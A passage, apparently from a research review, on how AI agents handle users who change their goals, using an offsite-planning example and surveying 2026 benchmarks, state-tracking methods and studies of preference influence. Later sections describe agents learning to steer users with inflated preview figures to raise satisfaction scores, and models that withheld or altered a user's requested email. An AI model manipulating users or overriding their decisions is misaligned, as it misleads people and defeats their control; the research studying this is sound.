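| Hold off booking the hotel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the list of dietary needs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
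| Look for a cheaper restaurant | No | No | Perhaps |

The agent can therefore apply the rule for asking to each action instead of to the whole diagnosis. The offsite should last one day whatever the diagnosis, so asking about the cause to decide its length would waste the manager's time, however uncertain the agent was. Only the choice of restaurant depends on the diagnosis, because a manager who gave up Lisbon over the fares may want to save money on dinner too.

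If the restaurant matters enough, the agent should ask about it. "Should I keep the dinner at 90 euros a head, or look for something cheaper?" is easier to answer than "Did you change your mind?" and sounds less like an accusation. The answer also gives the agent the decision it needs, which an admission that the user had changed their mind would not.

An agent can do the work that is useful under every explanation, such as finding a free date for twelve people, while it waits for the manager to settle the rest. Ghose and colleagues' robot does something similar when it fetches ingredients that several recipes share. In their building-site example, rain drives a bricklayer indoors to put up drywall. The buckets and water that the robot has already brought are still useful there, but mixing more mortar would be a waste.

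Following the latest statement is a good default, but that statement can contain a slip too. The manager may have typed "one day" and meant "one day later". If the agent shows a revised one-day plan near the office before booking anything, the manager has another chance to object, and the agent doesn't need to ask a separate question. Asking directly is safer before actions the agent can't undo, such as cancelling a room with no refund, because the manager may only skim the new plan.

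The agent can leave the cause open in its dated records by noting what the manager wrote instead of what the manager wanted. For example, it could write "on Monday the manager wrote 'two-day'; on Tuesday, after seeing fares of 4,800 euros, the manager asked for one day; cause unknown". This entry is accurate under every explanation. Lesh and colleagues' agent similarly records an unknown goal instead of forcing an action to fit a task it knows.

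### Can users say what they first wanted?

An agent can ask the user about the cause, but the answer may not be reliable. The best-known evidence comes from research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they were given something other than what they chose. In an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of faces and picked the one they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the switches. Many explained the choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

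Hall, Johansson and Strandberg found something similar with moral opinions in 2012. They gave 160 people a paper questionnaire and secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after participants had marked their agreement or disagreement. When participants read out and explained their answers, 69 percent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view.

An agent can't rely on asking "Did you want one day all along?" to learn the cause of a reply. A manager who now prefers one day might sincerely say yes, and have good reasons ready, even if the preference is new. The agent would then record a misunderstanding when the goal had changed. The coherence shifts in the studies by Simon and colleagues support this concern, since people's reasons tend to move into line with the option they favour.

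In the experiments, the researchers deceived people about what they had chosen, whereas an agent normally has the user's exact words and can show them. The record shows what the manager wrote, but not whether they meant it. The agent should quote the request instead of paraphrasing it, because people who accept a reversed version of their own opinion may well accept a mistaken summary of their request. For the same reason, a yes to "You originally wanted one day, correct?" is weak evidence that the manager did want one day.

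Users also don't have to remember anything to say what they want now, and most of the agent's decisions depend on their current wishes. A question such as "Does the 9,000 euro limit still apply?" therefore avoids the problem of false memories, but the answer could still depend on how the agent asks, as it did for the people who priced bets in the casino.

Even an unreliable answer about the past can be worth having. In the worked example with a cost of 6, acting on the best guess has an expected loss of 2.7. If the agent asks and then follows an answer that is wrong with probability e, the expected loss is

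1 + 6e

This is lower than 2.7 as long as e is below about 0.29. We can't estimate e from the choice blindness studies, because failing to spot a magician's trick is different from misremembering your own request a minute later. An agent could also combine the answer with the other cues instead of simply believing it.

For training and testing, developers need the cause even when the user's next plan doesn't depend on it. They could record the probability of each cause instead of assigning each reply a single one. If an agent gave 100 replies the same posteriors as in the worked example, the developer would expect about 14 misreadings, 31 slips and 55 changes of mind, without knowing which reply was which. Labelling all 100 as changes of mind would hide the roughly 14 cases in which the agent made a mistake. These totals depend on the probabilities being accurate, and checking that requires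 some sessions in which the cause is known, for example because the user wrote down what they wanted before the agent showed them anything.

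## Do agents follow the new goal once the user has stated it?

No matter how an agent explains the manager's reply, it now has to plan one day near the office instead of two days in Lisbon. Benchmarks from 2026 suggest that agents do this less reliably than if the manager had asked for that from the start. The drop in reliability is often large, but the change of goal seems to cause only part of it. Much of the rest comes from receiving a request in pieces.

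### What a change costs

In the second half of 2026, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, IntentFlux, to measure the effect of stale intent (requirements that the user has replaced or withdrawn). Its main test has 125 tasks, such as writing code, solving maths problems and querying databases. A simulated user begins with some requirements and then edits them. If G is the current set of requirements, each edit does one of the following:

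- **Add:** G becomes G ∪ {g}
- **Delete:** G becomes G − {g}
- **Replace:** G becomes (G − {g}) ∪ {g′}

The manager's "one day" replaces "two days". In IntentFlux, the user also introduces some requirements and later withdraws them. IntentFlux includes these only if obeying them would change the grade. The user never repeats the final request, so the agent has to work out what still applies.

GPT-5.4 fully solved 76 of the 125 tasks (60.8%) when it received the final request in one message, but only 28 (22.4%) in the conversations with the most changes. The other seven models solved between 57.6% and 64.0% of the tasks with a single message and between 18.4% and 26.4% in the conversations with the most changes.

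The hardest conversations are also long, averaging 37 turns in a calibration run. To test whether length alone explained the low scores, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B conversations of the same length in which the user stated the whole final request at once and then only confirmed that nothing had changed. The model's mean score, which allows partial credit, was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in these longer conversations, and 0.469 in the conversations with changes. The extra turns alone therefore lowered the score only slightly.

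But this control removed more than the changes. It put every requirement in the first message, whereas in the other conversations the requirements arrived a few at a time. Chen and colleagues separated the two effects in Intent-Eval, a benchmark from September 2026, by giving eight models several versions of the same 414 tasks:

| Version of the task | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 91.7% |
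| Spread over several messages | 55.4% |
| Spread out, and the user asks two clarifying questions | 51.0% |
| Spread out, and the user proposes a change and accepts it | 49.9% |
| Spread out, and the user proposes a change and rejects it | 47.4% |

Spreading the task over several messages lowered scores by 36 points. An accepted change lowered them by another 5.6 points, but two questions that changed nothing lowered them by 4.4, so only about one point seems to come from the change itself. The change had a larger effect when everything was in one message. Models scored 90.9 percent when the message stated the revised task directly, and 85.1 percent when it stated the old task and then changed it.

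The kind of change matters too. In July 2026, Tack and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which the user revealed a missing detail, revised a stated one or switched to a different task. This table gives its accuracy in percent:

| What the user did | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the whole task at once | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Revealed details twice | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
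| Revised details twice | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Switched task twice | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All six of these | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

The manager's reply revises two details, the length and the place, so the third row is the closest match. Two revisions lowered GPT-5.5's score by 2 to 4 points on three kinds of task. They seem to have helped on the software tasks, but there were only 50 of those, so 4 points is two tasks. Switching task lowered scores far more in maths and database queries. Models performed fairly well immediately after a switch, but worse when the user then revealed or revised more details.

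Some of the largest drops in these results have little to do with how well the agent understood the user. GPT-5.1 fell from 72 percent to zero on the software tasks because it kept reaching the limit of 100 tool calls per turn, nearly all of which it used to look through files.

### Ideas the user has rejected

In Intent-Eval, proposals the user rejected hurt performance more than changes the user actually made. In one task, Jairus earns $0.80 for each job and Jenny earns $0.50, and the question is how much more Jairus earns if they do 20 jobs each. The user suggested raising Jairus's rate to $0.90, then rejected the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered $8 instead of $6.

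Chen and colleagues looked at tasks that a model got right without a proposal and wrong with one. The rejected idea appeared in 446 of the 748 wrong answers that followed a rejection (60 percent). After an accepted change, the old requirement appeared in 201 of 649 wrong answers (31 percent). They checked explanations and code comments as well as the result, so a wrong answer might mention the idea without using it.

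Accuracy falls further as the user keeps suggesting changes. In four models, it fell by 20.8 points after the user had proposed and rejected four changes to the same requirement, compared with 8.1 points after four rounds of clarifying questions.

The effect of a rejected proposal varies among newer models. The published rates imply that it lowered the share of tasks solved by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 3 for Claude Sonnet 5. Accepted changes did not reduce Claude Sonnet 5's overall success, as it solved 257 of the 414 tasks when the user accepted a change and 253 when nobody proposed one.

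This may be a drawback of previews that show several options. If the manager looks at four venues and picks one, the other three stay in the conversation. The user made the proposals in Intent-Eval, so it isn't clear whether options suggested by the agent would cause as much confusion.

### Changes during longer tasks

An agent that books travel is already clicking and typing when the user interrupts. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, April 2026) tested how agents handle such interruptions using InterruptBench, which contains 165 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a map. The researchers first ran each agent on an incomplete or incorrect request, then replayed the run and interrupted it 60 percent of the way through. The interruption added to the request, corrected it or removed a condition from it.

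When the user interrupted to add a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55 percent of tasks within 30 further actions, and the other five models completed between 23 and 44 percent. When the user corrected the request, Claude Opus 4.5 completed more than 50 percent within about 15 actions. Most of the successes came within the first ten actions, so agents that could adapt tended to do so quickly.

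Zou and colleagues compared interrupted agents with agents that never received the new information, not with agents that had it from the start, so these figures don't show how much the interruption reduced task completion. A model that completes 55 percent of tasks after an interruption might have completed 60 percent, or 90, if it had received the full request at the start.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison in a setting close to a real preview. It gives a simulated developer the full requirements for 75 coding tasks. The developer starts with a vague request, reviews the agent's plan, looks through its files and brings up requirements one at a time. This behavior is based on the "expert nitpickers" in SWE-chat.

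Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7 percent of the tasks when it had full instructions and 26.7 percent when it worked with the developer. GPT-5.5's solve rate fell from 48.0 to 24.7 percent, and its average cost per attempt rose from $2.78 to $9.84. Because the developer's goal never changes, these differences again come from receiving the request in pieces.

Raghavendra and colleagues also had a model label the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful attempts. About a third of the labels were for requirements that the simulated developer stated but the agent never carried out. About 12 percent were for requirements that the developer forgot to mention, which is a fault in the test. When an agent forgets a stated requirement, the problem is the opposite of stale intent, because the agent loses something that still applies. For example, if a manager shortens the offsite to one day, the agent might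 also drop the vegetarian meals.

An agent can also acknowledge a new goal without achieving it. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, October 2025) tested customer service agents on users who move through a fixed list of goals, such as checking their transactions and then disputing one. It counted an agent as having recovered from a shift if the agent acknowledged the new goal and didn't hand the user over to a human. On new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2 percent of shifts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6 percent. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher on average than GPT-4o on the tasks themselves, 69.9 percent against 59.5. These models are now old, and the users were mostly moving on to the next goal on their list, which is easier to follow than a reversal.

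### Where the old goal survives

A language model normally rereads the whole conversation each time it replies. After the manager has written "one day", the conversation still contains the words "two days in Lisbon" and several pages of planning for Lisbon, and nothing in the text marks those pages as out of date.

Old requirements also remain in conclusions the agent has already drawn. Suppose it calculated that flights would cost 4,800 of the 9,000 euros and noted that 4,200 were left for everything else. When the manager drops the flights, that note becomes wrong, but it mentions neither flights nor Lisbon. So an agent that removes every reference to Lisbon could still reject a good local venue because it costs 4,500 euros.

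Zhang and colleagues argue that summaries can preserve such conclusions because they look consistent. Many agents shorten long conversations to save space, so the researchers tested two systems that do this. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.354 with one and 0.392 with the other, compared with 0.367 when it read the full conversation. An agent still needs to know which parts of a shortened conversation are valid.

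Details of the old goal can also remain outside the conversation, in the website or app the agent is using. In a case from Zou and colleagues, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user specified a different starting point. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field and had the map recalculate the route. An agent planning an offsite could likewise update its plan but leave two nights selected on the booking site.

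Agents can make mistakes after a change even when they don't keep the old requirement. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often left a deleted requirement out of the answer, as they should. When a requirement was replaced in tasks that used tools, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong place. For example, an agent told "one day" might book one hotel night.

### Dropping the flights and everything that depended on them

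StateForge, a method that Zhang and colleagues propose, keeps a separate list of what currently applies. A language model called the tracker updates the list after each user message. It records which entries the user stated and which the agent inferred from those, so it can remove an inference when its basis changes.

In the version of the offsite example where the team works in Berlin, the list might contain the entries below before the manager replies. The last column shows what should happen to each entry when the manager writes "No, one day, somewhere near the office".

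| Entry | Where it came from | After the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 12 people | The request | Keep |
| Budget of 9,000 euros | The request | Keep unless the manager changes it |
| Two days | The request | Replace with one day |
| Lisbon | The request | Replace with near the office |
| Flights for 4,800 euros | Lisbon and 12 people | Remove |
| One hotel night | Lisbon and two days | Remove |
| Start at noon | The flight times | Remove |
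| 4,200 euros left to spend | The budget and the flights | Remove and recalculate |
| Dietary needs | 12 people | Keep |

The method then works as follows:

1. The tracker compares the reply with the list and finds two replacements, one for the length and one for the place.
2. It removes conclusions that rested on the old values. The flights go because Lisbon has gone, and the noon start and the 4,200 euros go because the flights have.
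3. StateForge places the updated list between the earlier conversation and the manager's latest message, so the agent reads it just before it plans.
4. The agent writes a new plan. A final check compares its format with what the user asked for and can make the agent try again.

With StateForge, the mean score of Qwen3.5-122B on the 125 tasks rose from 0.367 to 0.467. When the researchers supplied the true final list instead of the tracker's version, the score was 0.549. With the whole request in one message it was 0.778. StateForge therefore closed about a quarter of the gap, and a perfect list closed 44 percent of it. (The same model scored 0.469 in the test of conversation length, so scores from different experiments aren't directly comparable.)

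More than half of the gap remained even when the agent had a perfect list, probably because the agent could still see the old conversation. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

It is also unclear whether tracking dependencies helps. In a second run, StateForge scored 0.428 and a plain recap that used as much compute scored 0.441, but the difference was not significant. Tack and colleagues found that restating the user's full current request at every turn also helped GPT-5.5. Its accuracy on database queries after two switches rose from 65 to 75 percent, compared with 80 percent for the original task.

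Sometimes the user can provide the recap. In live tasks such as ordering a delivery, Qwen3.5-122B's partial-credit score fell from 0.697 to 0.594 when the user changed the request. It was 0.720 when the user restated everything at the end. The model fully completed 19 percent of tasks in all three cases. A manager could help by writing "So that's one day, twelve people, near the office, for up to 9,000 euros". The agent could also put this sentence at the top of its revised plan, where the manager can check it.

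Keeping the list doesn't require a large model, since a tracker with 9 billion parameters did about as well as one with 122 billion. Zhang and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter model to do this tracking in its own reasoning, which raised its score from 0.296 to 0.461 but slightly lowered its score on tasks without changes.

The agent shouldn't automatically reuse the list for the next offsite, because constructed preferences can fade within a week.

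### Replacing the conversation with a new request

A more drastic method is to replace the conversation the planner sees with a summary. *RECAP* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite each conversation as a single sentence about what the user now wants, and gave the planner only that sentence. In one example, a user asks for an Italian restaurant, the agent asks whether they would like pasta or pizza, and the user decides on Mexican food instead. A planner that read the whole conversation included searches for pizza and pasta in its plan. Given a good rewrite, it would search only for a Mexican restaurant.

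Human judges compared plans made from the full conversation, an ordinary summary, and a guided rewrite produced with instructions to capture the user's latest intent. When the user's goal had shifted, they preferred the plan from the guided rewrite in 50 percent of its comparisons and the alternative in 5 percent, with ties in the rest. They preferred the plan from the ordinary summary in only 2 percent of its comparisons and the alternative in 50 percent. A summary that faithfully reports both the old and new goals may lead to a worse plan than using the full conversation.

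Rewriting has its own weakness, which Mitra and colleagues call a "fake intent shift". Suppose a user wants to learn Python and JavaScript and, when the agent asks why, says they want to build mobile and web apps. A rewriter that detects changes too readily may reduce this to "Build mobile and web apps", and the planner then sets up a software project instead of lessons. Similarly, if the manager explains that the offsite is for new colleagues to get to know each other, the agent shouldn't replace the offsite with a welcome lunch.

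StateForge leaves the old conversation in view, which may distract the agent but also lets it notice mistakes in the list. RECAP removes the distraction, but the planner can't recover anything the rewriter left out or misunderstood. The IntentFlux results suggest how much this choice could matter. Its single-message condition, which amounts to a perfect rewrite with no history, scored 0.778, against 0.549 for a perfect list with the history still there. A sensible compromise might be to give the planner the rewritten request and any finished work that is still valid, such as the dietary list, and let it look up the old conversation only when it needs to.

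### Actions the agent has already taken

Changing a request doesn't cancel a hotel room the agent has already booked. Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Do this instead*, using robots that take spoken instructions. Their method covers people who correct a mistake or change their mind partway through a task.

A robot that is corrected before it starts only has to replace the old instruction, but it must recognise that the new one is a replacement. "Pick up a box from the white table" followed by "pick up a box from the blue table" sounds like two jobs. Adding "actually" to the second makes it a correction of the first.

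If the robot has already started, it has to work out whether it can switch to the new action at once or must first undo something it has finished. A robot that is picking up a knife when the user says "actually, pass it towards me" only needs a new path for its arm, but one that has already moved several objects to the wrong place may have to move them back. To do this, a robot needs a safe way to stop and an up-to-date record of its surroundings. In a user study, people's interpretations of such corrections agreed with the method's at least 90 percent of the time overall.

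The same questions apply if the manager replies after the agent has begun booking. The agent should first stop buying tickets, then check each completed action against the new plan. A hotel reservation conflicts with that plan, but if cancellation is free until Friday, the agent can keep the reservation until the manager has approved a local venue. If the agent has already sent the invitations, it needs to draft a second message to the twelve guests.

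Non-refundable tickets are harder to handle. The robot's method suggests what to undo, but the money is lost whichever plan the manager chooses. The agent should report the loss before it cancels anything else, because the manager may change their mind again on learning the cost of leaving Lisbon. It should also check the booking site instead of relying on its notes, for the same reason the map agent needed to check the "From" field.

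### What the benchmarks leave untested

Only one of these benchmarks makes the user wait for a particular result before changing the request. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) tests agents that keep looking for something on the user's behalf, such as a car or a ticket. In the harder cases, the user changes the request (an "intention shift") only after the agent has found an option that meets the original one. In one example, a shopper wants a small washing machine for no more than 2,500 yuan. When a suitable one becomes available, the shopper says that an employer has reimbursed some expenses, raises the limit to 3,000 yuan and asks for a quick-wash feature too.

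Claude Sonnet 4 completed 98.15 percent of the simple cases and 72.22 percent of the harder ones. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash often closed the task or stopped responding when they should have looked for a machine that met the new conditions. There were only 54 harder cases, and they were longer, so the change of goal may not account for the whole drop.

The agent's offer determines when this shopper states new conditions, but a language model wrote those conditions before the conversation began. The shopper would therefore ask for a quick wash even if the agent had just offered one. The table compares the benchmarks on whether the agent's offer affects what the user wants, and on whether they distinguish a slip from a changed goal.

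| Source | Date | What changes | Does it depend on what the agent showed? | Does it separate slips from changed goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rana and colleagues | October 2025 | The user moves to the next goal on a list | Partly, for timing | No |
| Mitra and colleagues | December 2025 | The goal shifts or becomes more specific | No, the conversations are fixed | No |
| Shi and colleagues | January 2026 | The user alters the conditions | For timing only | No |
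| Zou and colleagues | April 2026 | The user adds, corrects or removes details | No | No |
| Tack and colleagues | July 2026 | The user reveals or revises details, or switches task | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | September 2026 | The user proposes a change, then accepts or rejects it | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Second half of 2026 | The user adds, deletes or replaces requirements | No | No |
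| Raghavendra and colleagues | 2026 | The user reveals more of a fixed goal | Yes, for feedback and timing | No |

Despite its title, *When Users Change Their Mind* doesn't test changes of mind separately. Zou and colleagues define a "revision" as fixing a query that was mistaken to begin with, which is a slip. Whether the user slipped or changed their mind wouldn't affect the paper's scores, but it could affect other parts of a plan, such as the choice of restaurant. A benchmark could give agents the same plan followed by either "sorry, I meant one day" or "not at that price", and check whether only the second reply makes them look for a cheaper restaurant.

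The benchmarks also don't test users whose new goal comes from the preview itself. SWE-WhatIf is the closest, but its simulated users can only ask for things that real users had asked for. An agent that has just written a detailed plan for Lisbon has filled the conversation with its own conclusions about Lisbon. This might make a change of goal harder to follow than in IntentFlux, where the old requirements come from the user.

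SWE-WhatIf is also the only one of these tests to include GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The newest models in the table's benchmarks are a generation older, so current agents may do better than these figures. None of the benchmarks measures how well an agent cancels, corrects or reports what it did for the old goal. An agent could therefore get full marks for a one-day plan without cancelling twelve people's tickets to Lisbon.

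## When is a change of goal prompted by a preview the user's own?

An agent that cancels the Lisbon tickets and books a day near the office has done what the manager now wants, but it also wrote the preview that changed the manager's mind. If the preview quoted flights at 7,000 euros when they cost 4,800, the manager's new goal rests on a false figure, even if the manager sincerely wants it. This could happen without anyone planning it, because some natural ways of scoring agents reward changing a user's mind this way.

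### A reward for steering

Suppose an agent succeeds at half of the Lisbon trips it tries to arrange (goal A) and at 95 percent of the local days (goal B). Its developer scores it by the share of users who have what they want at the end of the session. A hundred managers ask it for a Lisbon trip.

If the preview is accurate and all the managers stick with Lisbon, 50 of them get what they want. If the preview exaggerates the fares and 60 managers switch to a local day, the number is

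40 × 0.50 + 60 × 0.95 = 77

The score rises from 50 to 77. But suppose that, when they made the request, the managers thought a local day was worth 0.4 of a Lisbon trip. By that first standard, the totals are

Accurate preview: 100 × 0.50 × 1 = 50

Exaggerated preview: 40 × 0.50 × 1 + 60 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 42.8

So measured satisfaction goes up by 27 while the managers lose 7.2 by the standard they started with.

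The loss depends on a local day being worth only 0.4 of a Lisbon trip. If it had been worth more than about 0.53 (0.50 / 0.95), the managers would have gained by switching, even by their original standard. An honest agent could then have persuaded them just by saying how often its Lisbon trips fall through, and the score doesn't distinguish that warning from the false fare.

The agent can mislead users without intending to. Training reinforces whatever tends to come before a high score, so if the agent tends to score higher after inflating fares, it will inflate them more often. It could also describe the local venue more favorably, which is harder to detect.

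One partial remedy is to score the agent's success against how often agents usually achieve the same goal. An average performance then scores zero on either goal, so the agent gains nothing by moving people from a hard goal A to an easier goal B. But it also gets no credit for honestly warning them that A often fails.

Another option is to score the agent by the user's first goal. The agent would then lose points whenever the true fares led a manager to prefer a local day, and it could avoid this by leaving the fares out of the preview.

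### Which of the user's goals should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this choice with a model in which the user's goal can change. An assistance game keeps θ fixed, but here the agent's action aₜ can affect θ as well as the state of the world s:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability of the next state and the next θ, given the current ones and the action. In this model, θ covers anything that affects how a person judges an outcome, including beliefs and emotions. Three simple objectives for the agent differ only in which θ does the judging:

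- **Initial:** the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀), which judges every step by what the user wanted at the start.
- **Real-time:** the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), which judges each step by what the user wants at that moment.
- **Final:** the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H), which judges every step by what the user wants at the end.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob would initially rate this at −100, but once he believes, he rates each further exposure at +100. A real-time objective therefore favours converting him once the system plans at least three steps ahead. A final objective favours it even with a single step, because it uses only the converted Bob's preferences.

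Under the initial objective, the assistant leaves Bob alone if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, it keeps showing him theories and draws him back whenever he begins to doubt them. The objective can also lead people away from what they first wanted. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition gets him writing and keeps him writing after he comes to hate it.

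Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles the final objective, because people rate an answer after reading it. An answer can therefore earn a high rating by flattering the reader or hiding information.

They compare five further objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | The user as they would have become without the agent | Gives up on changes for the better that need the agent's help |
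| Constrained real-time | The user at each moment, but only if the agent leaves their preferences to develop as they would have anyway | May rule out almost any useful action |
| Myopic | The user at the present step, ignoring the future | Some steering pays off at once |
| Privileged | One version of the user, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the user could become | May permit nothing except inaction |

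A myopic objective, which counts only immediate reward, would do little to stop an agent from steering users through previews, because a single message is enough to steer someone. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets the click immediately and loses the user's trust only later.

ParetoUD is their own cautious proposal. It allows a policy π only if every possible version of the user expects to do at least as well under it as under doing nothing (π₀):

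EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(π₀; θ) for every θ

It then picks a passing policy for which no other passing policy is better for some versions of the user and at least as good for the rest. This rule is often too strict, but it is too lax in the worked example. If the alternative is no offsite, the exaggerated preview passes, because even a manager who wants Lisbon gets some benefit from a local day. The accurate preview doesn't rule it out either, because managers who have come to want a local day do better under the exaggerated one.

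Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable, such as one where Bob dreads piano lessons at first and comes to love them. The formal structure alone may therefore not be enough to tell which influence is acceptable, and we also have to look at how the change came about.

### Rules for how preferences form

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) starts from the premise that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so developers should govern how the systems do it. Its model separates the agent's action, aₜ, from the interaction structure, mₜ, which covers how the agent presents information, frames options and asks for replies. For example, booking a hotel is an action, while showing the hotel's price above its photographs is part of the interaction structure. Both can change the user's preferences,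 so a developer who examines only the bookings will miss any influence from how the agent presented the options.

They propose five limits on an agent:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not set a person's immediate wants against their longer-term commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should still approve of what happened when they look back.
- **Bounded influence:** it should not shift preferences too far or too fast compared with a chosen baseline.
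- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make the factual beliefs behind a preference less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The inflated fare plainly breaks the fourth rule. The third is harder to apply to previews, because a manager who sees the true fares may drop Lisbon within seconds, which is a large and fast change. Kanwal and Tran leave designers to choose the size of each limit, how to measure it and the baseline. They criticise ParetoUD because an agent can always satisfy it by doing nothing, but a developer can't yet use Kanwal and Tran's rules to decide which previews to allow.

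In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) place less weight on preferences themselves, arguing that people construct them from their values and reasons. They treat a stated preference as evidence of those values and reasons. If the manager asked for two days in Lisbon only to give the team time together, switching to a local day to avoid losing hours to travel would serve the same value.

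In such cases the agent can aim for informed preferences, meaning what the person would want if they knew more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't help when someone's values themselves change, since the new values may be no better informed than the old ones. They suggest holding a general-purpose assistant to standards for a good assistant that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A good human assistant would mention the fares and wouldn't inflate them to save work. It is less obvious how prominently a good assistant would display them.

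An agent that looks for a user's deeper values can also use them to overrule the user. In *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), six models, all older than today's best, helped a simulated founder work through concerns about taking a company public. After ten turns, the founder decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. The models carried out that decision in only 9 of 90 responses. In another 36, they wrote an email that changed the decision to a pause or a delay, and in the other 45 they withheld the email.

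The founder's change of mind came from the conversation, much as the manager's came from the preview, and most responses failed to respect it. Ammann's *The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays, argues that AI systems should not prevent legitimate changes of value, just as they should not cause illegitimate ones.

### How much can a preview move people?

Experiments with AI-written text have found effects ranging from almost none to very large. In an early one, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side, and it affected the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that people accept such text more readily when they feel they are still in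 control, and that by personalising it they take its framing into their own reasoning.

The clearest evidence about choices comes from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored and promoted those books in one of five ways. "Detection" in the table is the average share of people's guesses about which books were promoted that were correct, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

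| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placing the sponsored books first in the chat didn't significantly change the share of users who chose them compared with search. Persuasion nearly tripled that share, and the labels didn't significantly reduce the effect. These chatbots had instructions to persuade, though, and an agent that unintentionally learned to steer users during training might be less effective.

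Yang's second experiment, with 360 people and a scripted assistant, is closer to a preview. Participants played an investor who withdraws from a startup and asks the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant showed one group of 60 a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference, and 45 of them sent it. Afterwards, 70.0 percent of the group said they wanted a suspension, compared with 43.3 percent of those who had received the letter they asked for.

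The second figure suggests that many participants weren't firmly committed to cancelling, perhaps because the scenario had given them the goal. The effect of the substituted letter is therefore closer to the 27-point difference than to 70. Of the 45 who sent the wrong letter, 11 still said they wanted to cancel, so the letter changed their action but not their goal.

Participants who received the wrong letter were no more likely to feel that the assistant had tried to change their mind than those whose assistant had complied. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) likewise found that personalising advice to someone's context changed their decisions but did not detectably change how they rated the AI. A developer who relies on satisfaction surveys could therefore miss this kind of influence.

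The main evidence on the other side is a field experiment on political views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some participants, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the case moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

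The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to persuade, and 40 percent of its users never saw it mention basic income. An agent's preview doesn't have this limitation, because it deals with the decision the user is making, but a list of flights and hotels contains much less argument than a conversation designed to persuade. An ordinary preview probably has more effect than the covert chatbot and less than such a conversation, and the effect may depend on how settled the user's goal was.

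### An accurate preview

The most natural way to test whether a new goal is the user's own is to check whether the preview was accurate. This test explains what is wrong with the inflated fare, and it is fairly easy to apply because anyone can compare the agent's figure with the airline's.

But true information can also steer people, depending on its order. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to judge four products, including a camera and a dog leash, that they might buy for a friend. Everyone read the product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or the reviews themselves, then the other. The summary had more influence when it came first, while reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants said the reviews were more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summary had affected them. (Some of the summaries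 were deliberately altered to be negative, so this is evidence about order and not about accurate summaries in particular.)

Yang's suspension letter was accurate in the sense that participants could read exactly what they were about to send, but the assistant didn't tell them that it differed from their request. Yang recommends that an assistant disclose any departure from the request outside the document and ask for explicit approval. In the offsite case, the agent would write "You asked for two days, and this plan has one" above the plan.

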